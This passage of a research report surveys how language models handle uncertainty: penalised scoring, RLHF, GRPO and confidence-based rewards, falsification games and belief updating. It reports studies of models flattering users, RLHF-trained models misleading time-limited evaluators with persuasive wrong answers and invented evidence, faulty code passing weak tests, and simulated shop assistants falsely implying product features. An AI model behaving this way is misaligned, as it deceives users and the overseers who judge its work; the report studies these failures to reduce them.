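p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence, p, is above the target, t.

For a confidence target of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80%, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. A target of zero is the same as ordinary grading, in which any guess is worth making.

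The penalty chosen for wrong answers can reverse a ranking of models. The table shows what two OpenAI models would score per 100 SimpleQA questions under different penalties, calculated from results that Kalai and colleagues report. The models' prompts did not mention a penalty.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
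| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it is wrong more than three times as often. Its advantage came from guessing. When both models were instructed to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

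A test should state its penalty for wrong answers, not just apply it, because the right level of caution depends on the use. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one will each win under some scoring rules, and neither is better overall. Stating the penalty lets one model do best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. An observer can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at different penalties, without asking it for a probability.

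Current models can partly adjust their answers when told the penalty for mistakes. When Kalai and colleagues explained a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and that of xAI's Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Some of the earlier wrong answers were therefore guesses that the models could withhold. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they were still overconfident after being told the penalty and would have scored higher by never answering.

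Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has limits. Users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so a model that follows stated thresholds may still guess too readily in ordinary conversation. Scoring answers as right, wrong or absent also leaves out useful replies such as "probably in the 1840s, but check the date". Another objection is that some guesses are valuable. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests language models, argues that models should never make up facts but that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. Scientists likewise welcome bold conjectures as hypotheses, though reporting one as a result does harm.

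### Who penalises errors now

By late 2026, some prominent evaluations penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues credit Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report from early 2026, with a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This penalty corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

Artificial Analysis had introduced the same penalty in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and say that abstaining is better than being wrong. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that abstained every time would have come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but of the questions each failed to answer correctly,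 GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% and Grok 4 to 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 36% accuracy because it made fewer mistakes.

Scores have since risen a lot. On a revised question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Those figures imply that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly and about 9% partially or not at all. So when it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest such rate, 4%. Fable 5.2 ranks first on net score because its correct answers outweigh its errors at this penalty. A penalty of 9 points per wrong answer would make its score negative.

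General rankings give less weight to errors. Artificial Analysis' main index combines nine tests. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a low rate of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience counts for 5% of the score, and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%. Several other tests are still graded pass or fail, including a version of Humanity's Last Exam that counts for 10%.

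The 5% does create some penalty, but its size depends on the model's record. For a model that gets half the questions right and answers 30% of the rest wrongly, answering one more question raises the combined score only if the answer has more than about a 59% chance of being right. The break-even point differs for models with other records, so no single stated target would suit every model.

One of the firm's separate legal tests gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages a model from adding invented material to good work. However, a model that declines the task also gets no credit, so the test gives it no reason to decline when unsure. Graders have made progress in penalizing errors, but stating a numerical target in the question still appears to be mainly a research method.

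### Training on what people prefer

Developers also shape answers directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a number r. The difference between two answers' numbers predicts which one a rater will choose:

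probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. The average score minus this penalty is highest when each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

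These formulas have no term for truth. Truth affects training only if raters favour true answers, which they can't do reliably when they can't check them. Suppose someone asks about an obscure enzyme, and the model is equally likely to give a confident wrong answer or to admit that it doesn't know. Raters who can't tell that the confident answer is wrong prefer it 70% of the time. The reward model learns to score it higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If β is 0.25, training raises the odds of the confident answer from 1:1 to about 30:1, so the model gives it about 97% of the time, although raters preferred it only 70% of the time.

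The same process can produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants then on the market. To look for the cause, they analysed about 15,000 human comparisons of answers from the training data and found that whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of whether the rater preferred it.

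They then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually scored above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher almost half the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

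These results show that preference training can reward sycophancy, but it is not the only source of it. Sharma and colleagues observed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and further training increased some forms and reduced others. Raters also reward corrections they can recognise, which is one reason post-training reduces common misconceptions. The experiments are old, and none of the five assistants tested is current.

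The problem became public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Müller and colleagues point out that sycophancy complicates tests of whether models accept correction, because a model that changes its answer after a user objects may be accommodating the user rather than correcting a mistake.

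RLHF can also make errors harder to detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on two difficult tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After the training, people approved more answers, but the answers were correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs.

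The trained models produced more persuasive arguments for wrong answers, sometimes with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Some of their faulty programs passed the simple tests that evaluators ran but failed more thorough ones. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. The evaluators had limited time, and would have caught more of the errors with an hour and the right tools. But raters in commercial training also work under time pressure, and a scientist who asks a model to interpret a result often can't check the interpretation quickly.

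### Frankfurt's idea of bullshit

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of speech bullshit and distinguished it from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever serves their purpose without caring whether it is true.

Liang and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a measurement in *Machine Bullshit*. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and take the probability it gives to a statement as its belief. They then record whether the model asserts the statement when talking to a user. Their index is

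bullshit index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and assertion over many cases. A model that asserts only what it believes scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, because its assertions are the reverse of its beliefs and r is near −1. A model whose assertions have nothing to do with its beliefs scores near 1.

In one experiment, models acted as shopping assistants. Sometimes they had information on whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, and sometimes they had none. RLHF raised the index from about 0.38 to well over 0.6, while users' satisfaction rose by 48%. When the assistants had no information, they falsely implied that the product had the feature in about a fifth of cases before RLHF and in more than four fifths after it. The models were small and the shop was simulated, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial assistants, but in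 this experiment a standard training method made users more satisfied and the assistants less honest.

Some philosophers and researchers object to the word "bullshit" because Frankfurt was describing a state of mind, and calling a model indifferent to truth seems to credit it with attitudes. Hicks and colleagues, who argue that models are indifferent to truth, reply by distinguishing "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. But a rock also lacks concern for truth, so the accusation is much less interesting under the weaker definition.

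The index avoids this dispute because it only compares two kinds of output, but this also means that a high value can have other causes. For example, a model may give different probabilities in a multiple-choice question than in conversation because the formats differ. The measurement supports a narrower statement than the title, which is that RLHF can weaken the link between the probabilities a model gives and the claims it makes.

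### Rewarding only the final answer

Developers can avoid the raters' weaknesses by letting a program check the answers, as they do when training many reasoning models. The model solves a mathematics problem or writes code, and the checker compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests on the code. If the checker is sound, a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward, so this reward depends on correctness more directly than human approval does.

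But the grader usually checks only the final answer. One common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts reach the right answer. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempts get +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes every step of the successful attempts more likely and every step of the others less likely.

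Both of the two successes get +1.73, even if one is a sound derivation and the other contains two errors that cancel out. An attempt that ends with "I can't determine this" gets −0.58, the same as a confident mistake. When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the problem has no effect on training. This training therefore discourages abstention only on problems where a guess sometimes succeeds.

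How often a model gets a reward by luck depends on the task. Unsound reasoning will reach the right answer to a true-or-false question about half the time, but it will seldom produce the right ten-digit number. In formal mathematics, a proof checker verifies every step, so unsound reasoning isn't rewarded. Scientific questions are often more like true-or-false questions. If a model has to choose between two hypotheses and is graded only on its choice, it can ignore an experiment that contradicts the one it favours and still get the full reward half the time.

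The checkers also make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, which again rewards models for sounding convincing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a stricter test, which requires an exact match, may reject a valid answer because its wording is missing from the list of accepted ones. A model trained against such a test could learn to be less confident in correct answers.

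### Rewarding stated confidence

If the reward is the problem, developers can change it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q along with its answer. The reward is

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness, and the second takes away more the further the stated confidence was from the outcome.

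If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 100% confidence has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Stating 60% raises the expected reward to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36, and no other stated confidence gives a higher one. In general, a model that states its true chance p of being right has an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

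Some penalties for miscalibration lack this second property. Under a logarithmic penalty, a model would score zero for a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, but would average −0.19 for an honest answer with an even chance of being right. It would therefore score better by answering wrongly on purpose. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would get a perfect score on a test that measures only calibration.

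In the experiments, the method brought the model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the average gap between the two was 0.37 after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.03 with the new reward. On mathematics, the gap was 0.26 with ordinary training and 0.10 with the new reward. Accuracy stayed about the same. The main drawback is that the model still gives low-confidence answers, and users may ignore the stated confidence.

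*TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards abstention more than a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. Across four benchmarks, the method reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and raised a combined measure of truthfulness by 21.1%. However, a model that abstains misses questions it would have guessed correctly. It also learns a single level of caution, which may be too low for medicine and too high for brainstorming.

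*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) tries to train a model to follow whatever confidence target the user sets. It starts from an earlier attempt that used the penalty t/(1−t) with randomly chosen targets, and finds that the size of the penalty gave the model little signal for telling the targets apart.

The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. If two of eight attempts are right and six are wrong, a penalty of 9 points gives an average reward of −6.5 and a standard deviation of 4.33. The correct attempts again get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, the same as with a penalty of 1 or none. The penalty affects the result only when the group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A rule that gives the right incentives in theory can therefore lose most of its effect during training.

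The new method, RLEC, varies the target on a schedule designed to give a clearer signal while keeping training stable. A single model trained with RLEC learned to behave differently at different targets, including on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. This is close to the behavioural calibration that Kalai and colleagues proposed a year earlier.

A second October paper, *CalibraRL* (2026), applies confidence-based training to models that answer from supplied documents or abstain. It estimates confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer, which requires no extra questions or repeated samples. But an average can hide a single doubtful word. If 19 tokens in a 20-token sentence each have a probability of 99% and the remaining token, a date, has a probability of 5%, the average is still 94%. The measure would then mostly reflect how predictable the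 wording is, which is close to what this report calls plausibility.

All of these rewards depend on questions whose answers the trainer already knows, but nobody yet knows whether a live research hypothesis is true. The rewards also don't score how much a model's confidence changes after a new result. A model could learn to give accurate probabilities for trivia and competition problems and still adjust its confidence badly after a failed experiment.

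## How models choose which hypotheses and tests to pursue

If a model tests only cases that fit its hypothesis, it may never find evidence against that hypothesis, even if it would respond well to such evidence. Psychologists have used games to study this habit in people since 1960, and researchers now use the same games to test language models.

### Wason's number game

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. To find it, the participants proposed triples of their own, and an experimenter said whether each one followed the rule. They could announce a rule whenever they felt sure. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

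A game might go like this:

| Player's current guess | Triple tested | Does it fit the guess? | Does it follow the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Even numbers rising by two | 20, 22, 24 | Yes | Yes |
| Even numbers rising by two | 3, 5, 7 | No | Yes |
| Any numbers rising by two | 1, 2, 10 | No | Yes |
| Any increasing numbers | 6, 4, 2 | No | No |

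The first two tests fit the player's guess, and the player could keep running such tests forever without learning that the guess is wrong. The third test does not fit the guess, and the answer refutes it.

Wason measured confirmation bias as the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, so a lower ratio means more bias. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts his results. Six people got the rule right on their first announcement, and their average ratio was 1.79. The average was 0.24 for those whose first announcement was wrong, though 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule.

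### The same game with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues built a larger version for models. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". On each of 45 turns, the model guesses the rule, proposes a triple, and learns whether the triple fits the hidden rule, but not whether its guess is right. One language model judges whether any guess matched the hidden rule, and another turns each guess into a short program that checks whether the next triple fits that guess. People who checked both by hand agreed with at least 98.5% of their decisions.

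The study counts eleven models, three of which are Qwen3 models that appear twice, with and without written reasoning. Each played 80 games. Success ranged from 6% for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with an extra prompt (73% without it). Under the ordinary prompt, all eleven made more tests that were compatible with their guess than tests that were incompatible with it. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14, or about one incompatible test in eight, to 0.72.

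A model's tests sometimes contribute little to its success. GPT-4o found the rule in nine of 80 games, and its first guess was right in all nine. In the other 71 games, none of its 45 tests led it to the rule.

Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games. But confirmation bias can't be the whole explanation, because turning on reasoning raised success without raising the ratio:

| Model | Success, reasoning off | Success, reasoning on | Ratio, reasoning off | Ratio, reasoning on |
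|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With reasoning on, the two larger models probably improved because they made better use of the answers they received. Their opening guesses were right less often than with reasoning off, so better opening guesses don't explain the gains either. Some of the incompatible tests without reasoning may also have been accidents, with the model writing down a triple without checking whether it fitted its guess.

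### Two prompts from psychology

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two methods that help people with Wason's task. One of them, "Think in Opposites", comes from *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023). The player picks one feature of the example and tests a triple with the opposite feature. Someone who notices that 2, 4, 6 is increasing would try 6, 4, 2. Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) found in a follow-up, *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, that the method nearly doubled people's success. People who used it did not test more triples, but they repeated the same hypothesis less.

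The other method, "Dual Goal", asks the player to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples, which follow the hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which are all the rest. The task is logically the same, but a player who has to describe MED needs examples of it, and so has a reason to test triples that don't fit the current guess. Branchini and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which about 75% of people succeeded when the experimenters gave them 6, 4, 2 as an example of MED, but only about 20% did when the example was 4, 4, 4. Only the first example points to the feature that matters. The language models had to find their own MED examples.

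For the six reasoning models, average success rose from 42% to 55% with Think in Opposites and to 57% with Dual Goal. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 42% to 56% but doesn't mention that this covers only the reasoning models. For the other five models, Think in Opposites raised the average only from 19% to 25%, and Dual Goal lowered it from 19% to 13%. Neither prompt clearly changed how those five chose their tests.

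A further check suggests that using more incompatible tests is not enough by itself to solve more games. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 possible rules, said that all were equally likely, and allowed four tests. Think in Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but one still solved 79% of games and the other improved only from 77% to 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues think this version was too easy for strategy to matter much.

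### Training the habit into a model

A prompt affects a model only while it is in use, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the behaviour permanent. They recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed under the Think in Opposites prompt in 1,600 games with other rules, then trained the same models to propose those tests under the ordinary prompt.

They also tried the trained models on two tasks that the training did not cover. In the Blicket test, which comes from research on children, certain objects ("blickets") switch on a machine. The player must work out which objects are blickets and whether switching on the machine takes at least one of them, all of them or exactly one. In the mathematics task, they told the model when its answer was wrong and gave it up to five more attempts.

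| Task | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Qwen3-32B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Number game | 21% → 35% | 41% → 64% |
| Blicket test | 32% → 34% | 57% → 77% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 33% → 60% | 73% → 80% |
| BeyondAIME (harder mathematics) | 30% → 40% | 52% → 54% |

The larger model's gains on the number game and the Blicket test are statistically significant, as are the smaller model's gains in mathematics. The other four gains could be due to chance. On the Blicket test, the untrained 32B model solved 86% with a Think in Opposites prompt, which is still better than the trained 32B model did. When the 8B model learned from tests that the 32B model produced with prompting, its success rate on the number game reached 59%.

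The mathematics result is the most surprising and the hardest to interpret. A model that repeats a failed solution resembles a player who keeps testing the same guess, but the comparison has no control model given the same amount of training on tests written under the ordinary prompt. The extra training may therefore have helped for some reason other than teaching the model to look for contrary cases.

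### When a compatible test can refute

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, disputed the usual interpretation of Wason's task. They argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a "positive test strategy", a tendency to test cases in which the hypothesis predicts that something will happen. Such tests can still refute the hypothesis.

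Suppose a doctor thinks that a drug lowers blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Giving it to these patients is a positive test, and it could show that she is wrong if their blood pressure doesn't fall. But if the drug works for everybody, this test will succeed every time, and she will learn that her hypothesis is too narrow only if she also tries the drug on patients with healthy kidneys.

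Which kind of test can refute a wrong guess therefore depends on how the guess relates to the truth. In Wason's game, where the rule is "increasing numbers", all three of these guesses fit 2, 4, 6:

| Guess | Relation to the rule | Test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers rising by two | Too narrow | Only one that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 10 |
| Three different numbers | Too broad | Only one that fits the guess, such as 6, 4, 2 |
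| Three even numbers | Partly overlapping | Either kind, such as 6, 4, 2 or 1, 2, 3 |

Positive testing fails in Wason's game because the example 2, 4, 6 leads most people to guess a rule that is too narrow. In many laboratory experiments, though, a positive test is the natural way to try to refute a hypothesis. For example, a chemist who believes a sample contains a pollutant runs a positive test when she looks for its signal, and a missing signal is evidence against her hypothesis.

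Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, but the rules vary a great deal. "At least one odd number" fits seven in eight possible triples, while "all cube numbers" fits about one in 11,000. When the rule is that narrow, a wrong guess can easily be too broad, and compatible tests are then the right ones to make. The ratio is therefore an imperfect measure of bias in their games, but the gains in success from the prompts don't depend on it.

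### Games in which the first guess is too narrow

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) designed *FALSIFYBENCH* with this objection in mind. It uses words instead of numbers. The hidden rule is a broad category, such as animals, and the three starting examples come from a narrower one within it, such as vertebrates. A model that guesses "vertebrates" gets a yes for every vertebrate it proposes. It has to try a non-vertebrate, such as an insect, to discover that the rule is broader.

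Twelve models played 100 games each, with at most 20 turns per game. Success rates ranged from 12% for GPT-5-Nano to 75% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning training. Across all 1,200 games, a higher share of positive tests strongly predicted failure. In the fitted statistical model, raising that share from 30% to 70% cuts the odds of success to about a fifth, so a 60% chance of finding the rule becomes about 22%.

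Each model also refereed its own games, so wrong answers from the referee might have caused some of the failures. Bertolazzi and colleagues had a person check a sample from every game and found that these errors had no clear effect on success.

They also used a language model to classify how each guess related to the hidden rule. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, so a preference for positive tests was a handicap here. The models that made the fewest positive tests refuted their own wrong guesses most often. But an incompatible test refutes an overly narrow guess only if the answer is yes. For example, a player who guesses "vertebrates" and tests three kinds of furniture gets a no, as expected, and learns very little.

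This evidence is correlational because the study didn't change how the models chose their tests. *Failing to Falsify* did, but with less control over the rules. Together, the two studies make a good case that seeking contrary examples helps reasoning models when their first idea is too narrow, though neither tested today's leading models.

Some failures in *FALSIFYBENCH* may have come from the choice of hypothesis rather than the choice of test. Models sometimes ignored what the words meant and guessed rules about spelling, such as that every item starts with the letter "a". GPT-5.2-Chat made such guesses in 92% of the games it lost. But lost games also last longer, which leaves more room for strange guesses, so it is hard to tell whether the guesses caused the losses or the model made them because it had run out of ideas.

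### Counting the hypotheses that a test removes

Measuring a test by how many hypotheses it rules out avoids the dispute about positive tests. If N hypotheses fit the evidence before a test and M fit it afterwards, the test supplies log₂(N/M) bits of information. A test that halves the number of remaining hypotheses supplies one bit, whether or not it was compatible with the player's favourite hypothesis.

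*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in a version of the Blicket test with four objects, two of which were blickets. Players knew neither the number of blickets nor the rule, so they started with 32 possible hypotheses. Reducing 32 hypotheses to one takes five halvings, so no strategy can guarantee the answer in fewer than five tests.

GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in all 24 games in which any one blicket was enough, and in 22 of the 24 in which the machine needed both. People who chose their own tests succeeded in 48 of 51 games of the first kind and 34 of 51 of the second. The other five models each solved between 1 and 15 of the 24 games that required both. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study with the same pattern, in which models reliably found "any one" rules but, as adults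 often do, failed on "all needed" ones.

In the harder games that they solved, GPT-5 used an average of 10.4 tests, fewer than the human average of 11.2. Samiei and colleagues stress that models explored less efficiently than the best people, a group of six chosen for their high performance, who needed 8.5 tests.

So a capable model can choose informative tests when there are few possible explanations. Research problems usually have more, and in simulated gene networks, which a later section covers, agents rarely choose experiments that would distinguish between competing explanations.

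### The hypotheses that models leave out

A model can also keep an idea by never considering the main alternative, which is often that there is no effect or relationship. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this using 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's research question, background and hypotheses. Then 26 models received the question and background and proposed as many hypotheses as the paper had.

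The researchers counted substantive null hypotheses, in which the predicted result is the absence of an effect. Nearly every study that predicts "A increases B" uses "A has no effect on B" as a statistical baseline, but this doesn't count because it isn't the result the study predicts. One paper that did count predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not affect their feelings towards the opposing party. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would make people warmer towards the other side, and o3 predicted opposite effects on weak and strong partisans.

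Authors proposed a substantive null in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors proposed one, none of the 26 models did. The gap remained when models received the paper's whole introduction, minus the sentences that gave away the hypothesis. It also appeared for journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint and were probably too new to be in the models' training text.

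In the study, 6,749 scientists rated model hypotheses based on their own papers, and 5,259 of them supplied usable ratings of novelty, feasibility, probability and willingness to pursue the idea. The counts of null hypotheses come instead from a text classifier that was 99.5% accurate in testing. A 0.5% error rate matters when the quantity being measured is only 0.8%, but errors would produce the gap only if they affected human and model hypotheses differently.

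A larger difficulty is that the authors knew more than the models did. They could draw on experience and preliminary results, as Bao and colleagues note, and some may have predicted no effect because they had already failed to find one. Because fewer than 1% of papers hypothesize no effect, always predicting an effect is a reasonable way to guess what the authors wrote. But a model that does this is poorly suited to suggesting alternatives its user has overlooked.

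It is uncertain why models propose so few nulls. Scientists publish positive findings more readily than null ones, so the training text contains too few nulls, and models may reproduce rare patterns even more rarely. Post-training might reduce nulls further by rewarding agreeable answers. Bao and colleagues compared three pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Two of the post-trained versions proposed 71% and 91% fewer nulls, but the third proposed 3% more.

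By a measure of similarity in meaning, reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as the paper's own, while those from other models were more alike. The shortage is limited to one kind of hypothesis, and it doesn't show that models protect the hypotheses they do propose, since one such as "A increases B" can also be refuted if someone tests it.

Research systems often use a language model to decide which ideas are worth testing, and here too the models in the study rarely rejected ideas. They gave almost every hypothesis a score somewhat above the middle of the scale, whereas scientists gave weak ideas much lower scores. The correlation between the models' scores and the scientists' was 0.35 or lower for every quality. The models also gave higher scores to ideas from other models. On a nine-point scale for novelty, DeepSeek-R1 gave model hypotheses an average of 7.3 and the authors' own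 6.2.

Scientists were also biased, in that they were more willing to pursue ideas that seemed likely to be true than ideas that seemed new. Models can partly learn scientists' judgements. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the ratings, and in biology it picked the hypothesis a scientist had rated as more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, two independent reviewers of the same two conference papers agree on which is better about 61% of the time.

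## How models change their beliefs when new evidence arrives

A well-chosen test is useful only if its result changes what the model believes. Researchers have measured such changes in tasks where Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. In these tasks, models sometimes change their beliefs too little and sometimes too much, though some reasoning models make almost no errors when they have all the information they need.

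### The pull of an earlier answer

A language model's own words become part of the text it continues. People seldom contradict themselves within a page, so a model trained on their writing tends to stay consistent with the text so far. A hypothesis could therefore gain support merely because the model has written it down.

A model's earlier answers affect its later ones. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in the context. The model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They should have stayed the same on average, because random draws from a model's own probabilities contain no new information about the question.

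Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how much giving an answer makes a model stick to it. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B for the latitudes of towns, with two options for each, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options.

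The researchers then gave Gemma a second prompt with another language model's answer and that model's accuracy, from 50% (no better than a coin toss) to 100%. They had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Psychologists can't hide a person's first answer this way, because people remember what they said.

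Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible, Gemma switched only if an adviser disagreed. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer provided no new information.

Simple copying does not explain this. In another experiment, Gemma picked the even number from a pair, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the answer in 74.5% of cases when shown the replacement and in 8.8% when shown its real answer. The effect also persisted with invented towns whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it did not depend on recalling facts from training.

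Gemma's tendency to keep its first answer when that answer was visible disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another language model. Gemma then switched in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. This is strange because another model's answer is at least partly independent evidence, so it should count for more than a repetition of Gemma's own. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive for consistency with its own choices. An agent's hypothesis normally appears in its transcript as the agent's own words, the same condition in which Gemma switched less often.

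### Too much weight on contrary advice

In the same experiments, models also lost too much confidence when an adviser disagreed with them. When the adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule required. When the adviser agreed, its confidence rose only about 1.1 times as far as the rule required. The table shows how models responded to an adviser that disagreed. The researchers gave the OpenAI models harder questions, with the two latitudes closer together, so that all the models had similar accuracy.

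| Model | Changed its answer, first answer visible | Changed its answer, first answer hidden | Fall in confidence as a multiple of the correct fall, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | Not available |

A model can be both stubborn and too easily swayed because the two errors have different causes. Suppose Gemma is 75% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.7, so the odds should fall from 3:1 to about 1.3:1, which lowers Gemma's confidence by 19 points to 56%. If its first answer were hidden, its confidence would fall 2.58 times as much, to about 27%, and it would switch answers.

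When Gemma could see its first answer, the adviser's effect was about twice the correct size. In the example, that would take off 37.5 points, but seeing its own answer would add back about 21, leaving Gemma at about 59%. This is close to the right figure only because the two errors nearly cancel. The example uses average effects, so it is a rough guide to any single case. GPT-4o's errors did not cancel, and it usually gave in to the adviser even when it could see its first answer.

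Even poor advice could change Gemma's answer. An ideal reasoner would switch only if its confidence in its own answer was lower than the adviser's accuracy. When its original answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched at any confidence below 77% if the adviser was 50% accurate, and below 96% if the adviser was 70% accurate.

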